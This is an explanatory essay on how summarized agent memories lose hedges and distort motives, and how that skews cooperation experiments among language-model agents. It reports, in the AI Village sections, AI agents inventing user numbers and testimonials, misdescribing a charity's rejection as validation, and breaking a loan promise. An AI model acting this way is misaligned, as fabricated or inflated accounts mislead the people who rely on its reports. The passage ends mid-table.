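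A summary that merges these kinds of evidence might say "Bo accidentally exceeded the quota," which presents the excuse he gave Ana as fact. "Bo overfished to pay for a boat" presents Ana's guess as Bo's actual motive, and "Bo is greedy" turns one afternoon's fishing into a character trait. If the summary goes into the shared record, Ana and Cy may also learn what Bo wrote in his private note and act on information they could not otherwise have had.

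Recording each piece of evidence separately takes more words. "Bo took 25 fish against a limit of 10. He told Cy that he wanted the profit and told Ana that it was an accident. Ana suspects that he is saving for a boat" has 34 words and still leaves out the private note. "Bo overfished to pay for a boat" has seven. A length limit therefore pushes a model toward merging the evidence, even if it has interpreted the log correctly.

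Private notes are often the best evidence of a plan, but they don't always reveal motives. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running experiment by the research project AI Digest in which agents have memory files, their own virtual computers and a group chat. According to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (2025), one of these agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, invented testimonials and user numbers in emails promoting a puzzle game. Its private reasoning read only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". After running 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each, the project had found no case of an agent privately stating an intention to lie and then lying.

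The log supports the summary "The agent sent journalists user numbers that it had made up." Writing that the agent "shared its growth figures" would treat the emails as true, and writing that it "lied to journalists" would add an intention that its private reasoning doesn't show.

### How a remark becomes a fact

Certainty inflation happens to ordinary statements as well as to motives. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested it with mem0 and LangMem, which use a language model to extract facts from conversations and store them for later use. In one version of the test, a user complains about a broken coffee machine, mentions that a colleague named Alice has become an administrator, and says goodbye. From this, mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026."

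Both products turned all five versions of the remark into flat statements of this kind. A comparison system that stored each message word for word never did so in its tests. But Kwon counted a memory as flattened if it mentioned Alice's new role without a word such as "said" or "noted". The comparison system put "user:" before every message, which also counted as naming the source, so it was almost certain to pass.

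The five remarks were also more casual than doubtful. None contained a word like "probably", so the result mainly shows that the products dropped the speaker and the setting. Kwon tested explicit hedges on a third product, Zep, which stores facts as a network and updates them over time. Zep turned "rumor has it" into a flat fact for 11 of 12 people and dropped the source of an attributed claim for all 12. It never turned a statement with "probably" into a flat fact. Zep also kept the original message, so a reader could still find the rumour there.

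#### When a true remark goes out of date

In another experiment, nobody tried to plant a false memory. The user's remark that Alice had been promoted to administrator was true at the time, but she later lost that role and could only view files. Kwon gave each memory product four conversations that mentioned her promotion early and then moved on to unrelated topics. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used the stored memory to decide on four access requests per conversation.

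When the conversation mentioned that Alice had lost the role, mem0 and LangMem both updated their memories, and the agent did not wrongly grant any requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, both products still recorded her promotion as current, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of the requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

Each percentage comes from 16 requests, so the products differ by a single request. According to Kwon, the agent granted every request above Alice's real access level. The percentages therefore depend on how many such requests the test contained, and they don't estimate how often agents make this mistake in real use. Kwon constructed all the conversations and did not include the word-for-word system in this test. A full transcript would also have contained the outdated promotion, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from rewriting and how much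 from never receiving the correction.

The stored sentences show how rewriting can make an old remark harder to judge. LangMem stored Alice's promotion as having happened "last week", which readers can't place in time once the sentence is separated from the date of the conversation. mem0 kept an approximate date but added that she "is now handling deploys for the team". A simulated town has the same problem if its record includes the claim that Bo "now keeps his pledges" and he breaks one in a conversation that the summarizing model never receives.

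#### Which doubts agents act on

Keeping a hedge helps only if the agent that reads it becomes more cautious. To test this, Kwon put different versions of the false claim directly into the agents' prompts, without a memory product. The table gives the share of requests that three of the five models wrongly granted:

| Wording | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% | 81% | 81% |
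| "Alice is reportedly an admin" | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0% | 40% | 0% |

(The 81% is the same for every model because it reflects the mix of requests.)

Sonnet treated a claim marked "reportedly" like a flat statement but did not act on the one marked "probably" or on the rumour. Putting "a user states" in front of the claim made only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly more cautious. It wrongly granted 47% of requests, while the other four models wrongly granted 79% to 81%. So some agents may treat a summary that says "Bo told Ana that it was an accident" the same way as one that states the accident as fact. Keeping the source is still more accurate, and it would help researchers who read the summary later.

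GPT-4o-mini and Llama each gave 19 explanations for granting access based on a claim marked "reportedly", and none discussed the doubt. Sonnet discussed it in 18 of its 19 explanations, sometimes noting that nobody had verified the claim, but granted access anyway. Kwon counted these with a keyword search. An agent can write down a good reason for caution and then act against it, in which case a summary based only on its reasoning would misdescribe what it did.

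An overconfident record can also harm someone who has done nothing wrong. When Alice was an administrator but the memory listed her, with no sign of doubt, as only able to view files, all three models tested refused every request they should have granted. In a simulation, Bo could lose his partners if an unfounded rumour that he cheats is recorded as fact.

### Why a lost hedge rarely comes back

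In recursive summarization, once a summary states a guess as fact, the next summary is written from that version. A model that reads "Bo overfished to pay for a boat" can't tell that the boat was Ana's guess, so even a faithful rewrite repeats the error. If each rewrite has a 20% chance of dropping the hedge from a particular statement and nothing restores it, a statement that stays in the summaries has an 89% chance of appearing as fact after ten rewrites.

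Telling the model to be more careful can't solve the problem, because the wording of a summary no longer shows which statements began as hearsay. If 20 of 100 flat statements began that way and the model marks all 100 as doubtful, it weakens 80 that had good support. Kwon saw the same thing with access requests. When agents were told in the prompt that the memory was unreliable and that they should pass on any decision that depended on it, they passed on every request, even when the memory was correct.

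The first rewrite has to preserve the uncertainty. In one of Kwon's tests, an instruction to keep hedges when extracting facts reduced wrong grants from 45% to 10%.

Agents can also forget that they made something up. When the AI Village agent o3 got stuck creating a Twitter account, it invented a placeholder username and password. The project suspected that a later compression of o3's memory kept the placeholders but dropped the fact that o3 had invented them. The project also found that o3 made up placeholder data and then treated it as real far more often than the other agents did.

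#### What a second source can repair

A source outside the chain of summaries can correct a false statement. Kwon gave agents a false memory that Alice was an administrator and a staff directory that correctly listed her as able only to view files. The prompt told them to check the memory against the directory. Three models each handled 30 requests and wrongly granted none, without passing any on. They also granted legitimate requests when the two sources agreed. Agents followed the directory even without a warning about the memory.

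The directory was always right in this test, so the result doesn't show what happens when both sources are out of date. The second source must also be independent of the summaries, so it can't be another agent who has read them.

In a simulation, exact state can serve as the directory for some claims. The lake's stock can show that Bo took too many fish, but not whether he wanted a boat. For motives, the nearest equivalent is the original wording of what Bo said and wrote, which may be contradictory.

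Some mistaken beliefs about motives rest on a claim that agents can test. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* (2026) describes how the agent Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded "irrefutable proof" that a "hostile, intelligent adversary" was working against it through its computer. The previous year, the project had noted that Gemini blamed software bugs for its own mistakes in pressing buttons. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), the belief in sabotage lasted for weeks. Then the other agents talked with Gemini, it ran basic network tests that disproved the idea, and it retracted the claim the same afternoon. The tests could refute the supposed intention because no adversary existed. Since the conversation and the tests happened together, it is unclear which changed the agent's mind.

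### When other agents repeat the error

An agent in a group often hears a false claim from several others before it writes anything down. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, studied the effect on 13 models. They first put 4,838 multiple-choice questions to each model alone. Then they showed it messages from other agents, scripted to argue for a particular wrong answer, and asked again. Their main measure is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong:

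shift rate = (right alone, wrong after the discussion) / (right alone)

To test long-term memory, the researchers had the conclusions condensed into a short summary. The model then answered the question again, alone, with only the summary as background. In the condition where the other agents had no special roles, the results for four of the models were:

| Model | Right after the discussion | After one summary |
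|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% |

The shift rate fell for 12 of the 13 models and rose only for the small Llama model, with the average dropping from 50% to 39%. Summarizing therefore doesn't always strengthen a false belief, which is evidence against the simplest version of the drift argument.

Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to memory decay. Another possible explanation is that the models, once alone, could work out the right answers again as they had before the discussion, since their general knowledge had not changed. The results by subject partly fit this. On general knowledge, where models working alone made the fewest mistakes (9%), the summary step cut the average shift rate from 48% to 24%. On specialist tasks, where they made mistakes 29% of the time, it fell only from 59% to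 50%. The history questions fit less well, because the models found them hardest but recovered somewhat more than on the specialist tasks.

If this explanation is right, the improvement would carry over poorly to a simulation. A model can work out again what category an apple belongs to, but it can learn what Bo told Cy on day 3 only from the log, somebody's memory or the summary. The study also measured only one agent, surrounded by scripted ones, so it shows how a group can mislead an agent but not how a whole group comes to share a false memory. It used a single summary, and many of its questions, such as which film to recommend, had nothing to do with past events.

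The error became more persuasive as more agents repeated it. For GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shift rate before any summary rose from about 37% with one misleading agent to about 56% with seven, then levelled off. A shared record could have a similar effect if every agent repeats the same mistaken sentence from it.

Training agents to resist the group can make them less accurate. After training only on examples of resisting false claims, the small Llama model switched from right to wrong on 38.5% of the answers it had known, even though the other agents were giving correct information. Adding examples of accepting good advice reduced this to 1.1%.

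#### A rejection that became an endorsement

In the AI Village, a doubtful claim spread among the agents without anyone scripting it. The agents had built a tool that helps people check whether they qualify for benefits, and they emailed charities about it. Only Heifer International answered, and it turned them down in separate replies to two agents. One of these agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoned that the polite refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool. It then told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool.

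The claim grew over dozens of emails. Claude Opus 4.1, the other agent with a rejection, eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Its memory still contained the rejection, next to Sonnet's claim that Heifer's reply was "social proof", so better storage alone would not have prevented it from repeating the false version.

Repetition may not be the main cause either. When the agents later promoted their puzzle game, they had no misleading report to start from, yet most still began inventing facts, often after five to ten emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, writing seven emails that AI Village judged truthful. The goal of promoting something could explain the invented facts both here and in the earlier case.

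### A loan that became a pressure campaign

In the summer of 2026, the AI Village gave each agent its own goal. Claude Opus 4.6 had to earn as much play money as it could on Manifold, a prediction market website. It accepted a loan of 5,000 units and wrote on 5 August, "I absolutely intend to repay". Two days later it refused to repay, saying that doing so contradicted its goal, and bet on Manifold that it would not. This account comes from AI Digest's page on the agent, a summary generated by a language model, with a warning that it may contain errors.

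*When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by an outside observer, floomf2653, reconstructs the days between from the project's public logs. On the morning of 6 August, Opus 4.6 privately considered selling an investment at a loss because the loan was due the next day. That afternoon someone broke into its account and took money, which AI Digest's page says was later returned. Another agent, GLM-5.2, whose goal was the wellbeing of AI systems, began watching the messages that users sent to Opus 4.6.

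Several users asked for the loan to be repaid, and some used hostile language. At 3:24 pm, GLM-5.2 concluded that this was "a coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" and told the other agents. At 3:57 pm, Opus 4.6 edited its own notes, replacing an instruction to ignore all spam with "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". This turned an inference about the senders' motives into an instruction that covered polite requests as well as threats.

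The label also changed how the agents read earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 had passed on a request that Opus 4.6 send all its money to the lender. The next morning it found the request in an old chat, did not remember writing it, and wondered whether someone had hacked its account. According to floomf2653, no one had impersonated it. The message didn't fit the story the agents had settled on.

The agents later reinterpreted some of the users' payments too. Users had paid Manifold's ten-unit charge for sending a message to ask for repayment, and one had sent 5,000 units for the same purpose. The agents first treated these messages as part of the campaign, and a draft article by three of them then described the payments as the community restoring the stolen balance, with both versions omitting the reason the senders had given.

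floomf2653 argues that GLM-5.2's label led Opus 4.6 to break its promise. The order of events fits, but the agent's stated reason was its goal, and paying would have used up most of its balance. AI Digest's page confirms the promise, the refusal and the bet, but mentions neither the campaign label nor the change in memory. The agents were also editing their own notes, not repeatedly summarizing a shared record, so the episode illustrates how motives change in a record without measuring how often it happens.

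It also shows how much interpretation goes into a one-line summary. "Opus 4.6 resisted a pressure campaign" would present GLM-5.2's inference as fact. "Opus 4.6 never meant to repay" would treat its later refusal as proof that its promise was insincere, although its private reasoning on 6 August suggests it was still looking for a way to pay.

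## What a distorted record does to measured cooperation

A lender might lend to Opus 4.6 again after reading that it resisted a pressure campaign, but probably not after reading that it never meant to repay. Cooperation experiments measure these decisions. Even if researchers count every loan and refusal correctly from the raw log, the results can still depend on the summaries, because the agents read them before deciding.

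### Why cooperation can rest on a remembered betrayal

The usual model for such choices is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ana and Bo each choose every day whether to keep to the fishing quota (cooperate) or overfish (defect). If both cooperate, each earns R = 3, and if both defect, each earns P = 1. If only one defects, the defector earns T = 5 and the other earns S = 0. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) gives the game's general conditions as T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S.

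On any single day, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, because Ana can respond tomorrow to what Bo does today. How much that matters to Bo depends on the discount factor δ, the weight, between 0 and 1, of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. δ can also stand for the chance of another round. *Cooperation under the shadow of the future* reports an experiment in which people cooperated 9% of the time in one-round games and 38% of the time when another round followed with probability 3/4.

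The harshest response is the grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. Cheating then earns Bo an extra T − R once and costs him R − P in every later round. It does not pay if

δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R, or equivalently δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Maor (2010) notes in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* that grim trigger is an equilibrium (neither player gains by switching strategy alone) only if each player's discount factor is above a threshold. For the fishers, that threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Defecting every day is also an equilibrium, so a high discount factor makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

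### A record that can lose the betrayal

Grim trigger requires Ana to know on every later day that Bo cheated. Suppose instead that both rely on one shared record, and that the entry about Bo's cheating survives each night with probability q. They both defect while the entry is there and cooperate again once it disappears.

Let V be the value to Bo, counting all later days, of a day that starts with a clean record. Let W be the value of a day that starts with his betrayal on record. Then

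V = R + δV

W = P + δ(qW + (1 − q)V)

Subtracting gives V − W = (R − P) + δq(V − W), so

V − W = (R − P)/(1 − δq)

Cheating earns Bo an extra T − R today. With probability q the entry is still there tomorrow, which costs him V − W. He does at least as well by cooperating if T − R ≤ δq(V − W), and inserting the value of V − W turns this into

δq ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the fishers' payoffs, Bo gains 2 points by cheating and loses 2 for each day of punishment, so the threat works only if he expects at least one day of punishment, after discounting. If the record keeps the betrayal with probability q = 0.6 each night, δ must be at least 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If q is below 0.5, the threat fails however patient he is.

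δ and q affect cooperation only through their product, so forgetting has the same effect as impatience. A researcher who sees agents cheating each other might conclude that they are short-sighted, when in fact they have correctly predicted that the cheating will be forgotten.

The constant q is a simplification, because the first rewrite caused most of the damage in the coding-assistant studies. If a is the chance that a betrayal stays in the record through the first rewrite, and q the chance for each later one, the condition for the fishers becomes δ ≥ 1/(a + q). With one rewrite between meetings, the threshold is 0.78 using the curve fitted to the data of Dennis and colleagues (a = 0.40, q = 0.89) and 0.61 using the curve fitted to the data of Salle and colleagues (a = 0.69, q = 0.94). A constant q of 0.40 would have ruled out cooperation. Keeping recent rounds in full lowers the threshold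 further, to 0.54 if the record always keeps a betrayal for three rounds and then loses it.

Forgetting therefore harms cooperation most when partners meet rarely. In the simulated year with a rewrite every 4.2 days, two agents who trade once a month go through about seven rewrites between meetings. Cooperation is then impossible under the curve from Dennis and colleagues, and requires a δ of at least 0.89 under the one from Salle and colleagues. Both curves describe project facts and task rules, and the record of a betrayal may last longer or disappear sooner.

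Forgetting also makes a clean record less informative, which impatience does not. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) models agents who meet one partner when young and another when old. An agent who cheats a cooperative partner when young gets a mark, which may disappear before the next partner can see it. Suppose half the agents are honest, the other half cheat when young, and half of the cheats meet a cooperative partner and get a mark. If no marks disappear, two thirds of the agents with clean records are honest. If all the marks disappear, everyone has a clean record and only half are honest, so a partner learns nothing from a clean record.

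In the model, an equilibrium is stable if behaviour returns to it after a small disturbance. Where some self-interested agents cooperate in a stable equilibrium, a higher chance of clearing marks lowers cooperation. If every mark disappears, all the self-interested agents defect.

### When forgetting helps

Agents also defect by mistake, and a perfect record then makes the punishment last. Suppose that each day of cooperation carries a 2% chance that one of the fishers overfishes by accident, so that accidents come after 50 days on average. A punishment lasts q/(1 − q) days on average:

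| Chance that the entry survives each night | Average punishment | Days without punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 days | 97% |
| 0.95 | 19 days | 72% |
| 0.99 | 99 days | 34% |
| 1 | endless | 0% in the long run |

The accidents barely change the threshold for δ, so patient players do best with a record just reliable enough to deter cheating. A researcher watching the pair in the first row would probably call them forgiving, although they punish every day the betrayal is still on record.

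### What models do with a longer history

Language models may not reason like the players in these calculations. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models in four repeated games, with three runs per setting. Two or three copies of the same model played for up to 500 rounds. Their prompt gave the chance of another round as 99% and listed the exact moves and payoffs of the most recent 0 to 80 rounds, depending on the setting.

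With no history, the agents cooperated less than half the time in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Two rounds of history usually raised cooperation sharply. With longer histories, cooperation fell in 18 combinations, by 3 points (Mistral-7B in the Trust Game) to 85 points (GPT-OSS-120B in the same game). In the other ten, it stayed at 90% or higher whenever the agents could see at least two rounds.

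Incentives can't explain the decline in cooperation. With perfect memory, the thresholds for sustaining cooperation in the four games range from 0.25 to about 0.63, far below the 0.99 in the prompt. Two rounds of remembered punishment would make cheating unprofitable in all four games, and a longer memory only strengthens the threat of punishment.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the history or its content was responsible. They kept 80 rounds in the prompt for the Trust Game but replaced the older ones with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. The table compares cooperation rates in that test with those in their ordinary runs.

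| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds only | 2 real and 78 invented rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 51% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 29% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 51% | 97% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2% | 45% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 38% | 45% |

The middle column resembles a summary that has dropped old events, and the last column resembles one that has replaced them with a friendlier, false history. Omission alone raised cooperation in all five models, and the false history raised it further. In three of them, the false history turned a mostly defecting group into a mostly cooperating one. It had much less effect on GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B, so "restored" is too strong for those two.

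A partly false history had a much weaker effect. When the latest 40 rounds were real and the other 40 invented, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-4-Scout cooperated only 11% and 12% of the time. In the Traveler's Dilemma, another of the four games, some invented histories mixed full cooperation with full defection. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time after an entirely cooperative invented history and 3% after a mixed one, while both Llama models cooperated almost always after both. An occasional betrayal left in an otherwise softened record may therefore undo the softening's effect on some models and make no difference to others.

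The reason a long list of past moves has this effect is less certain. As the history grew, words about risk and betrayal stayed about equally frequent in the models' written reasoning, but words about trust and mutual benefit became rarer, by 57% for GPT-OSS-20B. Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on texts that reasoned about the future, and it cooperated far more in all four games. But 98% of texts selected this way ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Asking for a decision without written reasoning also often increased cooperation. With 80 rounds in view, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 100% of its Trust Game moves without reasoning and 7% with it. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation collapsed with or without reasoning.

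*How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) reports an even steeper decline in a different setting. Its 100 agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash with assigned personality scores, moved around a plane and played the prisoner's dilemma with whoever was nearby. They cooperated 90% of the time with no history, and 26%, 14% and 8% of the time with one, two and three past interactions per neighbour in the prompt. The agents could always see what their neighbours were currently doing and move away from defectors, which may be why they cooperated without any history. The software also flipped 3% of choices at random, so the histories contained defections that no agent had chosen. Without the personality scores, cooperation mostly persisted.

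People show a milder version of the pattern. According to *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, cooperation rose sharply when players could see any history and was highest when they could see two rounds.

### Expecting to be forgotten and reading a false past

Bo decides whether to cheat by predicting what Ana will know later. The forgetting threshold concerns this prediction, so it matters only if he has been able to learn that records fade. Ana responds to what she actually reads, and the experiments with invented histories concern that response, which can change even if nobody suspects that the record is wrong.

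Both effects can occur in the same run. If the record omits betrayals, cooperation may rise at first because victims stop retaliating. It may then fall if agents notice that cheating has no consequences. An average over the whole run could hide both changes. The outcome also depends on what the prompt reveals. The Diplomacy agents described earlier knew they would not see the negotiation log again, and an agent without such a warning has less reason to expect others to forget.

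Researchers could separate the effect of a distorted record from the effect of expecting one. In some runs, they would give every agent the same record but tell only some of them that it often loses old events, so any difference in cooperation would come from what the agents expect. In other runs, they would keep the instructions the same and change only the record. Liu and colleagues changed the number of visible rounds and also stated that number in the prompt, so their agents could have taken it into account. But foresight would have made them cooperate more when the history was longer, and many cooperated less.

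### One agent remembers and the other does not

So far Ana and Bo have shared a record. If each keeps a private memory instead, one may lose an event that the other still has. Suppose both follow a reasonable rule: they answer an unprovoked defection with one day of defection, and they accept one day of punishment for a defection of their own. Bo overfishes on day 3.

| Day | Both remember day 3 | Only Ana remembers day 3 |
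|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ana punishes Bo, who accepts it | Ana punishes Bo, who sees an unprovoked attack |
| 5 | Both cooperate | Bo punishes Ana, who sees an unprovoked attack |
| 6 | Both cooperate | Ana punishes Bo |
| Later | Both cooperate | They go on taking turns |

From day 4 on, the forgetful pair cooperates in only half of its moves, and each agent earns an average of 2.5 points a day instead of 3. As far as each agent remembers, neither has broken the rule since day 3. The feud occurs only because one agent remembers accurately and the other has a gap in its memory. If both had forgotten, they would have gone straight back to cooperating.

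If two memories each keep an event independently with probability r, the chance that exactly one still has it is 2r(1 − r). This is 18% when r is 0.9, 50% when r is 0.5, and 18% again when r is 0.1. Conflicts over a particular betrayal should therefore be most likely in the middle of a long run, when some memories have lost it and others have not. In a group of ten, the memories don't all match 65% of the time even when r is 0.9. These figures are too high if one model writes all the summaries and tends to drop the same things, and too low if victims write down betrayals and offenders leave them out.

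Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, proved a more general result about players whose private information almost matches. Players can stay coordinated if their behaviour depends only on the last L signals, for some fixed L, because any disagreement about a signal stops affecting behaviour after L rounds. Under grim trigger, by contrast, an early event can affect behaviour indefinitely. A private grudge from day 3 has the same kind of lasting effect. When such effects are possible, even tiny differences in what players saw can destroy the equilibrium, because a player can be in one frame of mind and almost certain that all the others are in another.

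The theorem covers only strategies in which each player strictly prefers the prescribed action, and some strategies that rely on randomizing avoid the problem. It also doesn't account for players talking to each other. Language-model agents can talk, so Bo could ask Ana why she overfished, but he might not believe her answer if his own notes don't record the event she describes.

Liu and colleagues came close to testing this when they paired an agent that saw 2 rounds of history with one that saw 80. In the Trust Game, the short-memory copy of Llama-4-Scout cooperated 32% of the time and the long-memory copy 4%. The pair averaged 18%, compared with 45% for two short-memory agents and 2% for two long-memory agents. But the short-memory agent was always player 1, and the game gives its two roles different payoffs, so some of the gap between the paired agents may come from their roles.

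The three-player Public Goods Game has no such problem, and its results varied by model. When one copy of GPT-OSS-20B had a short memory and its two partners had long ones, it cooperated 38% of the time and they cooperated 5% of the time. Groups of Llama-4-Scout that mixed short and long memories cooperated about 90% of the time, more than groups whose memories were all short or all long, so unequal memories don't always cause a feud.

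### Reputation among many agents

In a town, agents often deal with partners they have never met and rely on what others have recorded about them. Cooperation that depends on reputation is called indirect reciprocity. The simplest record counts how often someone has defected. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) studies such counts when the record sometimes shows a cooperative act as a defection. Two players cooperate only if both have counts below a limit K. If the record shows 2% of cooperative acts as defections, an honest player reaches a limit of 3 after 150 meetings on average. A higher limit protects honest players for longer but also lets cheats defect more times before others stop cooperating with them.

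This works only for some payoffs. Let g = (T − R)/(R − P) be the scaled gain from cheating a cooperator and l = (P − S)/(R − P) the scaled loss from being cheated. For long-lived players and rare errors, Clark and colleagues show that such limits can sustain cooperation if

g < l/(1 + l)

but not if g is larger. The fishers have g = 1 and l = 0.5, so the right-hand side is 0.33 and the condition fails. It also fails for the prisoner's dilemma that Liu and colleagues used. The same payoffs that let a fixed pair cooperate can therefore be unsuitable for strangers who see only each other's counts.

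A count of defections does not show why someone defected. Ana gets a mark for refusing to cooperate with a known cheat, just as the cheat did for cheating. If she is one mark below the limit and the cheat can't hurt her much, she may prefer to cooperate and protect her record, and then nobody punishes the cheat. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) shows that some cooperation is possible for payoffs like the fishers', even when players can hide parts of their past. This holds only if the players' expected lifespans are neither too short nor too long.

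Under richer norms, individuals judge a refusal by who was refused. Theorists have identified eight such norms, the "leading eight", that can keep cooperation stable despite occasional errors if everyone shares the same view of each individual's reputation. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues found in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018) that most of the eight become unstable when individuals judge privately and sometimes misperceive what happened.

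*We both think you did wrong* (2023) describes how one disagreement leads to others. Suppose Ana still has Bo's betrayal on record but Cy has lost it, and Ana refuses to help Bo. Cy believes Bo is in good standing, so Cy thinks badly of Ana for refusing. Dee, who also remembers the betrayal, thinks Ana was right. If Dee later helps Ana, Cy may start to doubt Dee as well, and one missing entry will have hurt the reputations of two agents who did nothing wrong.

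A shared record prevents disagreement about reputations by giving everyone the same version of events, whether or not it is true. Hilbe and colleagues stress that stable cooperation needs both reliable information and synchronized reputations. Repeatedly summarizing a shared record can make reputations less reliable while keeping them synchronized. If the record wrongly clears Bo, then Ana, Cy and Dee will all trust him and won't disagree about him until he cheats again. If it wrongly accuses him, none of them will defend him.

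### Findings that could come from the record

Forgiveness is the easiest finding to get wrong. If Ana cooperates with Bo a month after he cheated her, she has forgiven him only if she could still access a record of the betrayal. Otherwise, she treated him as she would treat anyone with a clean record. The same applies to a group that appears to recover from a conflict once the summary no longer includes it.

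A finding that trust grew is also doubtful if the record became friendlier during the run. The invented histories raised cooperation by as much as 91 percentage points without any change in the models. Distrust can grow because the record became more hostile, for example by listing retaliation but not the offences that provoked it. If reputation seems to have no effect on behaviour, the agents may not take their reputations into account, or reputation marks may disappear from the record before the next partner sees them.

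The amount of history shown can also change which model ranks as more cooperative. With two rounds of history in the Trust Game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 93% of the time and Mistral-7B 38%. With 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-120B fell to 7% while Mistral-7B was at 35%. If each model also writes its own summaries, the ranking will partly measure how well each model summarizes.

Comparing two conditions with the same summarizer does not necessarily remove the distortion. Suppose a researcher lets one group of agents talk freely and allows another only to trade. The talkative group produces more text, so the summarizer rewrites its record more often. If that group is more forgiving, conversation may have helped the agents make peace, or the extra rewrites may have removed their old quarrels from the record sooner.

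## How to detect drift in a running experiment

To find out whether the talkative group forgave its cheats or just lost the record of them, a researcher has to compare its summaries with the raw log. Software often discards some of the data needed for this comparison, so the researcher has to arrange to save it before the first round.

### Saving the log and every summary

The software should add to the raw log without changing existing entries, and keep every version of the shared record, along with the prompt, the model that wrote it and the stretch of history it covered. If each summary overwrites the last, the final text no longer shows what it replaced. *MutMem* (2026) describes this problem for agent memory in general. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone edits the file. It can help show that the log is intact, but not that the agents' statements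 in the log were true.

The model version matters because switching models can cause a sudden loss of memory, which a researcher who doesn't know when the model changed could mistake for gradual drift. In the worst case that Zhu and colleagues found, the memory lost 64 percentage points more of its stored facts with a switch after 30 of 50 sessions than without one. A system that kept the original dialogue and searched it lost nothing.

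### Building the answer key

The answer key lists each promise, the act that kept or broke it, the victims and the reasons the agents gave. For the fishing example, the entry would include both of Bo's explanations and who heard each. The key should also include kept promises, for comparison. Where players attach pledges that software can check, as in Softmax's Diplomacy environment, the software can fill in part of the key. For promises made in ordinary prose, a language model can propose entries and people can check them against the log.

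An existing summary is a poor substitute for the log, even if an expert wrote it. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied software that drafts medical notes from recorded consultations. They compared 98 reference notes by clinicians with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Some notes overstated certainty, such as one that turned "i think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis. Extracting facts directly from transcripts worked much better, recovering 646 of the 650 facts that the human authors had listed in a test on invented consultations.

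The team also needs written rules for grading how serious each event is. Two models that graded the same medical details without such rules agreed little more than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18). Another pair that followed a written rubric reached 0.66, although it graded a different set of details. The team should finish the key before anyone reads the summaries, so that the summaries don't influence what counts as a betrayal.

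### Questions for a reader who sees only the summary

The probe questions go to a separate reader, either a person or a model, who sees only the summary. Asking the experiment's own agents would remind them of old events and could restart a quarrel.

The wording of a question must not give away the answer. A reader asked "Why did Bo break his pledge?" learns that he broke it. "Did Bo keep his pledge?" avoids this, but a reader who assumes a pledge was broken whenever the summary omits the outcome would still be right about every broken pledge. Each question should therefore allow the answer "not stated in the record", and the reader should answer the same questions about pledges that were kept, where that assumption would produce wrong answers.

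Additional test conditions show how much of a low score comes from the summary. As in the tests on coding conversations, the floor is the score of a reader with no record, and the ceiling is the score of a reader with the relevant part of the raw log. Wang and colleagues also added the lost instruction back after compaction as a control. All three models they tested then complied more than 98% of the time, so they could use the instruction when they had it. The summaries alone preserved only 13% to 28% of its effect. Using several models as readers also shows whether a result is specific to one model.

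Zhu and colleagues use a similar comparison to find where a memory fails. Suppose a reader answers 95% of the questions correctly from the log and 50% from the summary. The reader misses 5% even with the evidence in the log. To explain the 45-point drop, the researchers check whether the answers still appear in the summary. If they appear for 10 of those points, the reader overlooked them, and rewriting lost the other 35. A text search misses softened wording, so a person or a model has to check for it.

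Direct questions can also make a record look more useful than it is. In the same study, accuracy fell when the agent had to use a remembered fact in a task, such as writing an email to "my gym", without being asked for the fact directly. For the fishers, "Should Ana lend Bo her net?" is a harder test than "Did Bo keep his pledge?" because the reader has to realize that the old pledge matters.

### Four separate scores

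A single accuracy figure would combine a forgotten betrayal with one that the record blames on the wrong agent. Each event therefore needs four scores:

| Score | What the reader is asked | What the raw log supports |
|---|---|---|
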